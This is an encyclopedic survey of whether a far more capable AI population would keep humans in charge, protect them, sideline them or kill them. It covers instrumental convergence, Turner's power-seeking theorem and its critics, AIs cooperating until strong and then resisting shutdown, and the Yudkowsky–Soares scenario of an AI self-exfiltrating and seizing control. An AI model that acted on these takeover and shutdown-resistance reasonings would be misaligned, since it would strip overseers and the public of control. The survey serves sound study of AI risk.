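# Would a much more capable AI population keep humans in charge or push them aside?

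## The question, its possible answers and its history

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than people, and they could run such systems in very large numbers. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what such a population would do with humanity. Their answers range from willing service to extermination, and most fall under four outcomes.

Humans remain *in charge* if they make the final decisions and AIs carry them out. For example, a parliament votes to close a dam that every AI engineer in the country wanted to keep, and the AIs close it. Humans are *protected* if AIs make the final decisions and ensure human welfare. The same country would have no hunger and little disease, but the parliament's vote on the dam would be a request that the AIs could refuse. Humans are *sidelined* if AIs make the decisions and people survive only where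 this is convenient for the AIs, perhaps in a few upland valleys after solar panels and data centres have covered the plains. Humans are *eliminated* if AIs kill them, either on purpose or as a side effect, for instance by running so much industry that nobody can survive the heat outdoors.

*Superintelligence* is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also applies the word to AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. An *AI population*, meaning many systems and copies acting at once, could do that together even if no single member could. An AI is *misaligned* if its goals go against what its developers intended. An *instrumental goal* is something, such as resources or staying switched on, that an agent wants as a means to other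 ends. Much of the pessimists' case rests on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones.

In a *takeover*, AIs gain effectively all power without human consent. Amadori and colleagues describe a sudden version, in which one system cooperates until it is strong enough to turn against its makers, and a gradual one, in which AIs replace people in one economic, political and social role after another. Humans might also give authority away, by choice or through a series of small delegations. Writers argued over this *handover* in 2026.

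### Kindness and authority

Whether AIs would be kind to humans and whether humans would stay in charge are separate questions. In the protected outcome, the AIs are kind but humans are not in charge. The reverse is also possible, since AIs that felt nothing for people might still do exactly what people told them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow builds an argument on this gap in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He borrows a definition from the political theorist Philip Pettit, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A party with this power dominates even if it never uses it. The owner of a well-treated dog could mistreat it tomorrow, and a superintelligence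 that cared for humans would have the same power over them.

One reply is that a well-made AI would ask people what they wanted and then do it, as an executive carries out the decisions of a legislature. Sparrow grants that AI can work this way as a tool. But he argues that citizens can live freely under a government because they can overthrow it as a last resort, and the literature on superintelligence assumes that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. In his view, a machine that could harm people if it wanted to would dominate them, even if it were certain that it would never want to.

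That is a demanding standard. Most armies could depose the governments they serve, yet people still say those governments are in charge. In the ordinary sense of the phrase, humans with an obedient superintelligence would be in charge for as long as it obeyed, even if they were not free in Sparrow's sense. His argument is stronger against the mistake of taking good treatment of humans as a sign that they are in charge.

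The mistake is easy to make because common ways of sorting the debate have no separate category for a benevolent AI ruler. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines. Holders of the *dominance doctrine* expect the first state or company with superintelligence to keep it under control and overpower every rival, which would leave some humans in charge and the rest at their mercy. Under the *extinction doctrine*, humanity loses control and then either dies out or permanently loses its power. Holders of the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to take over much human work without transforming civilisation so deeply that control comes into question. A benevolent AI government would have to count as a permanent loss of human power, which puts it in the same category as extinction. Someone who cares mainly about survival would find that grouping strange, but Sparrow presumably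 would not.

### One machine or many

AI systems are software, so a developer that has paid once to train a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. If a million copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do ten million years of human work every year. They could also pool what they learned. Each new surgeon has to spend decades acquiring the skill almost from scratch, but an improvement to one model can go out to every copy at once. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a population can outmatch humanity through numbers and coordination even if each member is only as able as a very good scientist.

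Controlling many AIs is a different problem from controlling one. Shutting down one copy achieves little if thousands of others are running elsewhere, and if training has left a hidden flaw in the model's goals, every copy has it. But models from different developers might have different goals, and some people hope that AIs with opposed interests would hold one another in check. Humans might not benefit from such a balance, since great powers have often kept the peace among themselves at the expense of smaller ones.

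### From Butler to the second species argument

The question is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, applied the theory of evolution to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that a Christchurch newspaper printed on 13 June 1863 over the signature "Cellarius". He suggested that usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for animals. People were daily giving machines more self-regulating power, he argued, and this power would one day serve the machines as intellect had served humanity. He expected humans to end up as the inferior race, and to be to machines what the horse and the dog are to man.

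Butler expected the machines to be good masters. He wrote that people treat their animals kindly on the whole, and he thought that even the eating of meat had added to the animals' happiness. Machines would likewise have reason to treat humans well, because they would need humans to build, feed and repair them. That reason would hold only until machines could reproduce without help, a prospect he thought remote. He nevertheless called for war to the death against every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. The tone is playful, but the piece already contains several modern positions, including the view that mutual need would protect the weaker side.

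Butler later recalled that he wrote this letter before any other part of *Erewhon*, his satirical novel of 1872. In the novel he repeats the comparison with horses and dogs and criticises more sharply those who find it reassuring. He complains that many people seem ready to accept "so dishonourable a future" because they would probably be better off in it. Sparrow's objection to benevolent masters is much the same, but it rests on a theory of freedom rather than an appeal to honour.

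In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also compared humans to domestic animals. He told the journalist Brad Darrach that once computers had control, humans might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky's version is bleaker than Butler's because the machines would no longer need people for anything, and humans would have to rely on luck to avoid something worse.

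Later writers compared humans to wild animals rather than pets. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the name "gorilla problem" to the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Gorillas now depend on human decisions for their survival. The speaker in a short Big Think recording says that humans never conspired against gorillas and just did not care about them enough.

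In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo put the comparison in the form that most people now discuss. AIs will become more capable than humans at the tasks by which humans keep control of the world, he wrote, and if they do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page of 2024 from a research group that studies the future of AI, breaks the reasoning into premises. It omits Ngo's condition about obedience, and it runs together the loss of control and the loss of a good future. With the condition restored and the two losses separated, the argument goes as follows:

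1. Humans control the Earth's future mainly because their cognitive abilities exceed those of other animals.
2. AIs will come to exceed humans in those abilities.
3. These AIs will not want to obey humans.
4. AIs that exceed humans in those abilities and do not obey them will take control of the future.
5. Once AIs have control, the future will lose most of its value, with humans sidelined or eliminated.

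AI Impacts lists several objections to the first premise. Elephants are much cleverer than moths but have not come to dominate them. Calculators are better at arithmetic than any person but have no power over people, so the premise needs a narrower definition of "cognitive abilities". The most serious objection is that humans may owe their position more to language and stored culture than to individual brainpower, in which case one very clever machine would not necessarily gain the same position. This objection is much weaker for a population of AIs, because copies that share what they learn would have the human advantage in a stronger form.

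To support the fourth premise, AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2015 why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch" on humanity. He answered that they had reasons to, but humans could foresee threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be better at this than humans are. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the second species argument as a two-sentence summary of the danger but calls it "very far from airtight". Those who hold the main positions in the debate dispute different parts of it.

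| Position | Premise it disputes | Outcome it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| AIs would push humans aside without hating them | None | Sidelined or eliminated |
| Even slight concern for humans would be enough to spare them | 5, at least as regards survival | Protected, or sidelined but alive |
| Trade and law would give AIs a reason to leave humans in place | 5, and in some versions 4 | Humans keep their property and perhaps some authority |
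| Greater intelligence brings moral concern | 5 | Protected |
| Developers can build in care | 5 | Protected |
| Developers can build in obedience | 3 | In charge |
| Competition would sideline humans whatever AIs want | 3, as unnecessary to the conclusion | Sidelined |
| AI will not transform civilisation (the replacement doctrine) | 2, or its importance | In charge |

Most of the hopeful positions dispute premise 5 but not premise 4. They describe how humans might lose authority and still do well, so even a good argument for one of them gives no reason to expect that humans would stay in charge.

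### Where optimists and pessimists part

People who read the same arguments reach opposite conclusions. To find out where they diverge, three organisation scholars, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), analysed the Lex Fridman podcast in *Why They Disagree*. The podcast is a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Two language models separately broke down each guest's remarks on AI into chains of reasoning, labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgement, and supplied premises that the speaker had left unsaid. A third model compared the two results and produced a final version. The study was first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. The revised version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026 and yields 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, including 106 pessimistic ones on existential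 risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its prospects.

The models sorted the pessimists' reasoning on existential risk into 32 causal stories. The most common, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals with no place for humans. In 11 chains, technology in general outruns human control; in 10, a self-improving AI escapes human control; and in 9, AI progress outpaces work on safety. In another 7, AIs make humans obsolete and replace them as the dominant species. Only 2 chains treat the loss of human decision-making as the existential threat in itself. The counts are small and one interviewer chose all the guests, so the exact ranking means little, but the worry that moved Butler and Sparrow is clearly a minority one among these guests.

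Truong and colleagues then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and looked for the root of each dispute. Causal claims made up 40 per cent of the roots, compared with the 29 per cent expected if disagreement had followed the mix of premises. Forecasts made up 26 per cent, compared with an expected 11, and value judgements made up 11 per cent, compared with an expected 17. On this evidence, the two sides want similar things but disagree about how AI will behave, above all about whether its makers can design its behaviour or it will emerge in ways they cannot foresee.

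The size of the dispute over values is less certain than those figures suggest. An earlier version of the study, which counted a single root for each pair, put moral disagreement at about 1 per cent and disagreement over definitions at 17 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the revision. Disagreements over causes and forecasts have the largest shares in both versions, but the other shares vary with the method. The catalogue of causal stories also contains a clash of values that the percentages don't show. In four chains on the optimistic side, machines carry life and the human legacy into space even if biological humans die out. In two on the pessimistic side, machines also outlast humanity, but this is treated as a loss. People on the two sides can agree about that future and still disagree about *succession*, the replacement of humanity by AIs, which some of them regard as acceptable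 or even good.

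## The case that AIs would push humans aside without hating them

People who hold the most pessimistic of the main positions accept every premise of the second species argument. They expect AIs to have goals unrelated to people and to find people in the way of those goals, but they don't expect AIs to be cruel. An AI designing better batteries might have no opinion of humanity and still have a reason to take over the lithium mines and keep its operators from switching it off.

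### From harmless goals to conflict with people

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described "drives", or tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Such an AI will try to improve itself, stop others from changing its goals, protect itself from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He did not think harm was inevitable, and he meant the argument as a case for careful design.

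The usual form of the idea comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals (things it wants for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill in tax returns, but people with very different aims do it because failing to would interfere with most of those aims.

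Even an AI with a limited goal could have a use for unlimited resources. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI would keep checking as long as it had nothing better to do and checking didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

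Applied to humans, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI has a final goal that it could reach more surely with more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference.
2. The AI is capable enough to see this and act on it.
3. Humans hold land, energy and materials that the AI could use.
4. Humans could switch the AI off, change its goals or build a rival AI with different ones.
5. The AI does not value human lives or human authority enough to give up these gains.
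6. So, once the AI can do it at an acceptable cost, it takes the resources and ends the humans' ability to interfere.

Bostrom writes in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." He adds that an AI might cooperate while doing so served its goal and turn against people as soon as it did not. On this view, years of good behaviour under supervision would be weak evidence of how the AI would behave once it no longer needed its supervisors.

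An AI could end human authority without killing anyone, by removing people's ability to interfere. It could change the locks on the data centres, take over the chip factories and otherwise leave everyone alone. Instrumental convergence therefore supports a prediction that humans would lose control more directly than a prediction that they would go extinct. Anyone who uses it to predict extinction has to explain why an AI would still have reason to kill humans after they had lost control.

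The argument also changes when there are many AIs. Bostrom observes that a copy may care little about its own survival but has reason to protect the continued pursuit of its goals. A thousand copies with one goal might let their operators shut down any one of them but resist an attempt to retrain them all. He also warns that rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands. His boldest predictions, including the colonisation of the reachable universe, concern a single superintelligence with no serious opponent. A population of AIs would be much like that single agent if they were copies with the same goals, but not if their goals conflicted.

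An AI could pursue resources whether its goals were good or bad. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a strategy convergent if it would be part of the best plans for most goals that can be described briefly. Its examples include an AI that makes paperclips, one that keeps a single button pressed, and one that works for a flourishing civilisation of happy beings. All three would try to transport matter and energy efficiently. The danger to people therefore depends heavily on step 5, the claim that the AI does not value them enough.

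### The power-seeking theorem

For years this reasoning rested on examples, and critics suspected its proponents of projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019, published 2021) replaced the examples with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions an agent can take in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. A *reward function* gives every state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

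A small example shows how the proof works. An agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, its operators shut it down permanently. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in a library, a workshop or a garden. The agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, so only the reward in its end state matters. Suppose the rewards for these four end states are drawn independently from the same range of numbers. Each state is equally likely to get the highest reward, so the probability that the best one is on the right is 3/4. With 99 end states on the right, it would be 99 per cent. The agent avoids shutdown because there are more places to the right where the best reward could be, not because it fears shutdown.

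The argument doesn't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, say 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them, and another end state gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues generalise this by considering all rearrangements of a given reward function. Suppose that relabelling the states would turn one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set, and that the outcomes in these two sets share no states with the agent's remaining options. Then, for any starting reward function, the larger set contains the best outcome under at least as many rearrangements as the smaller set does.

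They also define power, as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from where it stands:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here *s* is the agent's state, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to later rewards. V\* is the most reward it can collect starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's power at the junction is 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws. After shutdown its power is 1/2, the average value of a single draw.

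In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts can kill the player, which leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Avoiding immediate death is therefore best for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

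### What the theorem leaves open

The proof covers optimal policies in finite worlds, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely learn optimal policies. Even within the model, seeking power is sometimes not optimal. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a small environment in which one action leads to power of 3/4 and another to power of 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

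The fork also treats shutdown as a single outcome, which suits some goals better than others. A cleaning robot that cared only about the kitchen would care a lot whether the kitchen was clean or dirty after it was shut down. Counting each possible kitchen as a separate outcome would not give the robot more options, because it cannot choose among them once it is off. Shutdown would end its influence over the kitchen, but if it expected whoever took over to clean just as well, it would lose almost nothing and have little reason to resist.

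A larger problem is that counting goals does not predict which ones AIs will have. A count of rearrangements gives every possible goal equal weight, but designers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but suspect that it may be hard to specify goals that give no incentive to seek power in harmful ways.

*Instrumental Divergence*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, grants the pessimists' assumption that an AI's desires are drawn at random, but finds that it gives their case little support. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown, and asks whether she would have a better than one-in-*n* chance of picking a particular option from a menu of *n*. An option can clear this low bar and still be unlikely. He finds that Sia would be biased towards options that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires or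 give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. For example, if all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only slow her down.

The milk example is a short errand, but the pessimists have long projects in mind. Part of Gallow's analysis also concerns one-off decisions, where an agent has no reason to collect resources because they have no later use. His finding that Sia would lean towards keeping her options open is more relevant to the dispute, and here he agrees with Turner and colleagues. But he denies that this is a lean towards power in the ordinary sense. For example, an AI might be able to either seize a port or go on advising a hundred firms. Seizing the port might commit it to defending the port for years, while advising would leave it free to do many other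 things. Gallow adds that having more options than everyone else can itself be a disadvantage, because it can provoke resentment and competition.

Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't plan to become a billionaire because he would rather have the time it would take. Some people reply that acquiring things would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever the agent does not want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. He is right about moral downsides, which exist only for an agent that cares about them. But time, energy and the risk of failure matter for almost any goal, and a more capable agent would need less time and energy and be less likely to fail.

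David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, breaks the argument into three claims of increasing strength:

- Power would help with many goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
- Many would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad, also a philosopher, thinks that only the third claim is strong enough to support the pessimists' conclusion and that their arguments do not establish that claim. He writes that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that an AI would disempower humanity, the pessimists have to show that it cares very little about such things or that some other goal outweighs them.

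Pessimists often argue that AIs would push humans aside because they will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would fear it. The pessimists' argument requires a much worse flaw, such as giving far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valuing some other goal so highly that enough of it would outweigh any harm to people.

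Proponents of this view often draw their evidence from very simple systems. In one case, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on nearly all of human knowledge would make that kind of error. To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best language model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This answer shows that a model can recognise the moral objection, but it is much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do with real power, since an AI could understand people's objections without caring about them.

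The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least a little weight to the welfare of people abroad. But states have conquered many of their neighbours without exterminating the inhabitants, so the comparison supports the hope that humans would survive more than the hope that they would stay in charge.

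Philosophers also disagree about some of the basic steps. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the only tendency on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and he doubts that the existing accounts can support the thesis.

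The argument has a further gap, because AIs could gain power without people losing any. An AI that ran all the factories on the Moon, for example, would have enormous power but need not take any from a town council in Portugal. Turner and colleagues admit that they do not yet formally understand when a power-seeking agent would disempower others. Gallow thinks that someone who does not know an AI's goals has no reason to assume that its power and humanity's are zero-sum. The philosopher Adam Bales has worked on what disempowerment means in these arguments, and Thorstad suggests that separating its different senses may reveal that the worst kinds are less likely. To show that people would lose power, the pessimists need to explain what humans have that an AI would want or fear.

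### Why indifference might be fatal

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would kill them, and he gives three reasons.

One is that living things contain energy. He recalls an old estimate, which he admits he had not recalculated for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere would yield about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Burning all the life on Earth would therefore give the AI only about as much energy as ten days of sunshine, but an AI that cared nothing for life would have no reason to turn down even that small gain.

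The sun is a much larger resource. An AI might surround it with a *Dyson sphere*, a structure that captures a star's entire energy output, or take it apart for materials. Earth would then freeze, and humans would die even if the AI never touched them. Some object that the universe has far more energy elsewhere, so the AI could leave our solar system alone. Soares answers that the AI could use both, and would take whatever was worth more than the effort of collecting it.

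Soares's remaining reason is that humans who have just built one superintelligence might build another. Humans alone might be no threat to the first AI, but a second one with different goals could be. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill everyone than to build a surveillance system that clever people could never evade, which would explain why an AI that had already taken control would still kill. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict, but that a very powerful one could guard against them using a tiny fraction of its resources. If Christiano is right, the threat from humans matters most early on, before the AI is strong enough to dismantle the sun.

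Soares also considers why humans have not destroyed some animals. Cows survive in large numbers, he argues, partly because nobody yet knows how to turn their parts into something more useful than a cow. Horses became far less numerous after the car arrived, and many of those that remain are kept because people like them. An AI that liked having humans around would spare them too, but he thinks nobody knows how to build one.

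This whole argument assumes that the AI is completely indifferent to humans. When readers objected that an AI might care slightly about people or might have something to gain by sparing them, Soares replied that he was only describing what an utterly indifferent AI would do. His case is strong for such an AI, which would have no reason to make even a very small sacrifice to keep humans' planet habitable unless doing so served some other purpose. But a slight preference for human survival could reverse the result if the sacrifice were small enough.

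### The claim that humans would only get in the way

Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals to differ from what the trainers wanted, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. They also hold that training a system to succeed amounts to training it to want things. If they are right, it is less reassuring than it sounds that designers don't choose goals at random, because the process that steers an AI away from arbitrary goals may also teach it to seek resources and get around obstacles, which helps with most hard tasks.

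Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not find people useful enough to keep around. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they say that a superintelligence building a power plant or designing an experiment would find that humans "just slow you down". A human and a chess program together play better than a human alone but worse than the program alone. Doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI working by itself. Even if a superintelligence valued diverse points of view, Yudkowsky and Soares say, it could get more diversity by designing a wide range of AI minds, which would also use less energy than people do.

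Yudkowsky and Soares's examples support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Chess and diagnosis show that human help can become worthless within a task, so people can't count on remaining useful as a superintelligence's assistants. But the examples don't show that an AI would gain much by removing people who weren't involved in the task. A chess program, for instance, would play no better if the spectators left. To show that an AI would gain from removing such people, Yudkowsky and Soares need Soares's claims about energy and rival AIs, or at least a world so crowded with machinery that people couldn't avoid being in the way.

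Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that there are far more possible outcomes in which an AI does something else than outcomes in which it builds a flourishing human civilisation. This argument has the same weakness as counting reward functions. There are far more ways to arrange steel and glass into a heap than into a greenhouse, yet greenhouses are common because people build them on purpose. The number of bad outcomes would settle the matter only if developers had almost no ability to aim at the good ones, and the two sides disagree about whether that is so.

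### The objection that AIs never evolved a wish to dominate

Many critics think the argument wrongly treats machines like animals. Turner and colleagues cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking AI come from attributing human traits to it. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives the fullest version of this objection among recent popular essays. It argues that natural selection is a brutal competition that tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it shaped humans and gorillas but not AIs. In the essay's view, intelligence alone gives a mind no particular goals, so two equally intelligent systems might have entirely different goals or none.

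The essay compares AI development to dog breeding. For thousands of years people have refused to breed from dogs that bit them, and most dogs are now friendly. Biologists call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AIs are domesticated too, because companies decide which models to build and release. Customers want systems that are safe and pleasant to use, so developers are under pressure to make them docile. Butler had expected the opposite, that machines would keep humans as humans keep animals.

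The essay also addresses a reply from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition among companies and armies is a form of natural selection and will make AIs selfish. The essay answers that selection produces selfishness when no one directs it, and that people are still directing this selection.

The objection is plausible as an account of where human aggression comes from, but the argument from instrumental convergence does not require AIs to be aggressive. Nobody gave the chess program Stockfish a survival instinct, yet it defends its queen and exploits its opponent's mistakes because those moves win games. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the most important concern is harm as a by-product, for instance when an AI uses up resources that people need. They quote the physicist Stephen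 Hawking's observation that someone running a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants. Human Progress also agrees with Bostrom that intelligence does not determine goals. This worries Bostrom, because an AI that lacks inborn hostility to people may also lack inborn sympathy for them.

The same reply applies to the essay's practical advice that AIs should not have even a hint of a self-preservation instinct and should never resist being switched off or reprogrammed. Removing the instinct would not be enough to prevent resistance, because a delivery robot with no fear of death could still work out that it would deliver nothing after shutdown. To make it accept shutdown, its designers would have to give it goals under which obeying a shutdown order mattered more than delivering parcels.

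The comparison with dogs is more useful as evidence that selection by humans can shape what a creature wants. This matters for step 5 because an AI that had come to care about people through training would have a reason not to push them aside. But breeders can select only on behaviour they see, and dogs never became strong enough to overrule them. Human Progress concedes that breeding has not completely removed wolf traits from dogs. A dog that occasionally bites is manageable because its owner can have it put down, but humans may be unable to shut down a superintelligence.

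### Whether they could, and what would happen first

Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national-security publication Lawfare, that Yudkowsky and Soares leave too much open to justify their near-certainty. Kraus finds it unclear how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one that could.

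Kraus doubts that evolution is a good comparison for the difficulty of setting an AI's goals. AI companies can pause training, test a half-finished model and change course, whereas no engineer was in charge of natural selection. The companies may also be able to use present AIs to help make the next ones safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI good enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks nobody can yet know whether that is true.

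His second question raises an issue that instrumental convergence doesn't address, which is whether an AI with a reason to take power would be able to take it. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable secretly copies itself out of its developer's control, starts a pandemic and eventually invents self-replicating microscopic factories. People could stop Sable at any of these steps. The developer could guard the model better, laboratories could check what they make and for whom, and cheap AI monitors could read everything Sable wrote. By then there might also be billions of other capable AIs, some on the human side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer those AIs either, and that the AIs might work together and leave humans out. The other AIs could therefore make a takeover harder or easier, depending on whether they shared Sable's goals and whether they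 trusted humans more than they trusted Sable.

Kraus's third complaint is that nobody in the story learns anything. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, but its makers do no serious safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects that an AI caused the plague. He thinks visible accidents and disruption would alarm people long before that point. Yudkowsky and Soares see less value in warnings and early tests, because they expect a sharp break between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs strong enough to do it. Methods that worked on weaker AIs might fail on the first AI strong enough to kill everyone. Without such a break, developers could learn something about each generation of AIs from the one before it.

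Fear could also drive humans and an AI into conflict, even if both would have preferred to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent, and that both sides might know this. Humans might then have a reason to shut the AI down before it became too powerful to stop, and the AI might have a reason to attack before they did.

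## The case that slight concern would be enough to spare humanity

Soares's argument covers an AI that doesn't care about people at all. Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt, who both regard an AI takeover as a serious danger, think that such complete indifference is a strong assumption. They argue that an AI that had already taken over would need so few resources to keep humans alive that even a faint wish to do so would be enough. They are asking whether people would survive the loss of control, and neither suggests that humans would be in charge afterwards. The dispute is therefore over whether humans would be protected, sidelined or eliminated.

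### The price of keeping people alive

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt imagines that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and want to expand their industry as fast as possible. Without some reason to protect people, they would probably kill everyone as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans. To protect people, the AIs could build at full speed until they had the capacity to make shelters, pause while they moved everyone inside, and then carry on. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay them by less than a month and very likely by less than a year.

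Even a month's delay would lose the AIs some resources, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies are always passing beyond the reach of anything sent from Earth. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or about one part in five billion of everything within reach. A month would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion. Greenblatt estimates more roughly that keeping people physically alive would take probably well under one billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have. Leaving the Earth habitable would take more than building shelters, but he thinks it would probably still use less than a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies, made by scanning their brains, might take about one trillionth.

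Nearly all of the resources for sparing humanity would be needed at the start. Greenblatt estimates that once expansion was under way, giving humans their own star would take far less than one part in 10²⁰ of the AIs' resources.

Christiano had already reached similar numbers in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on honouring gods they don't believe in and on treating fictional characters well. He argues that when an AI has so little to gain from killing people, the outcome depends on whether it has even a slight preference for or against humans.

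### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky thinks that a low price settles nothing. He wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) against a claim popular among people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room. He starts by working out how much sunlight the Earth needs. The planet blocks a disc of radius *r*, and at its distance *d* from the Sun the light has spread over a whole sphere, so the Earth's share is:

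πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that had enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's energy to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77.18. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault will not send a stranger $77.18 on request.

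Several readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so it would have been correct to predict that someone so rich would spare something for the less fortunate. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he claims only that a powerful mind will not give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. If Arnault gave away his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible uses for $77 than that.

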